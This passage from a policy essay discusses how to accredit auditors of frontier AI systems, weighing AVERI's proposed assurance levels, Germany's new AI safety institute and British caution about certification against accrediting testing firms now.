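The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit launched in January 2026, wants independent audits of frontier developers to become routine. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). These range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

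The levels rate how much an audit can establish, so they aren't enough to qualify an auditor, but an accreditor could use them to define the scope of a firm's accreditation. For example, a firm might qualify to run a two-week audit of a model's hacking abilities but not to monitor the developer's internal systems all year, which would take more staff, deeper access and much better security.

A government institute could assess frontier auditors, since it has relevant expertise and may already have access to the models. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety and security institute, but *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's scope as unsettled. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper from the TÜV association, calls for independent tests of frontier models and a binding international safety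 framework. An institute that both tested models and approved rival testers would need to separate those jobs, because it might be slow to approve a firm whose results contradicted its own.

### Firms now, or professional standards first?

The case for waiting is that an accreditor needs criteria to assess firms against. If nobody agrees on what a competent tester knows, assessors may reward firms for tidy paperwork and a famous name. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, supports waiting. It reports that in the other sectors it examined, certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and assessment techniques.

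This pattern in how other fields developed doesn't show that an earlier start would have failed. The unit itself advised against waiting passively and recommended discussing certification while the standards were still developing.

Waiting also leaves deployers without guidance they need now. They are already hiring testers, and a British insurer must choose one without help from accreditation or a professional register. A year after the roadmap, the first skills framework was still unfinished. Once it is finished, training providers will have to teach it and testers will have to qualify, which could easily take several more years. A code of ethics may come sooner, but an honest tester can still use a judge model that misses half the failures.

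Starting with firms carries the opposite danger, that buyers will trust an accredited firm too readily. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also show that skill doesn't prevent lenient reports when clients reward them. The British approach has more to offer here, because the consortium's code is meant to cover independence and accountability, which AI TAP's published criteria leave out. But a voluntary code will have little effect unless testers face consequences for breaking it.

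On balance, accrediting firms now is better for narrow, well-described tests, such as checking whether a chatbot answers correctly from company documents. The accreditor can compare the firm's work with a written procedure and correct its own mistakes at the next renewal. British caution makes more sense for broad claims, such as competence to judge any AI system or to rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model, because nobody has yet written requirements that separate good firms from bad ones.

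Countries could also combine the two approaches. UKAS could try accrediting firms for one or two kinds of chatbot test while the consortium finishes its framework. Singapore could later require each accredited firm to put a registered tester in charge of every report, so that both the tester and the firm would have something to lose by signing a false one.
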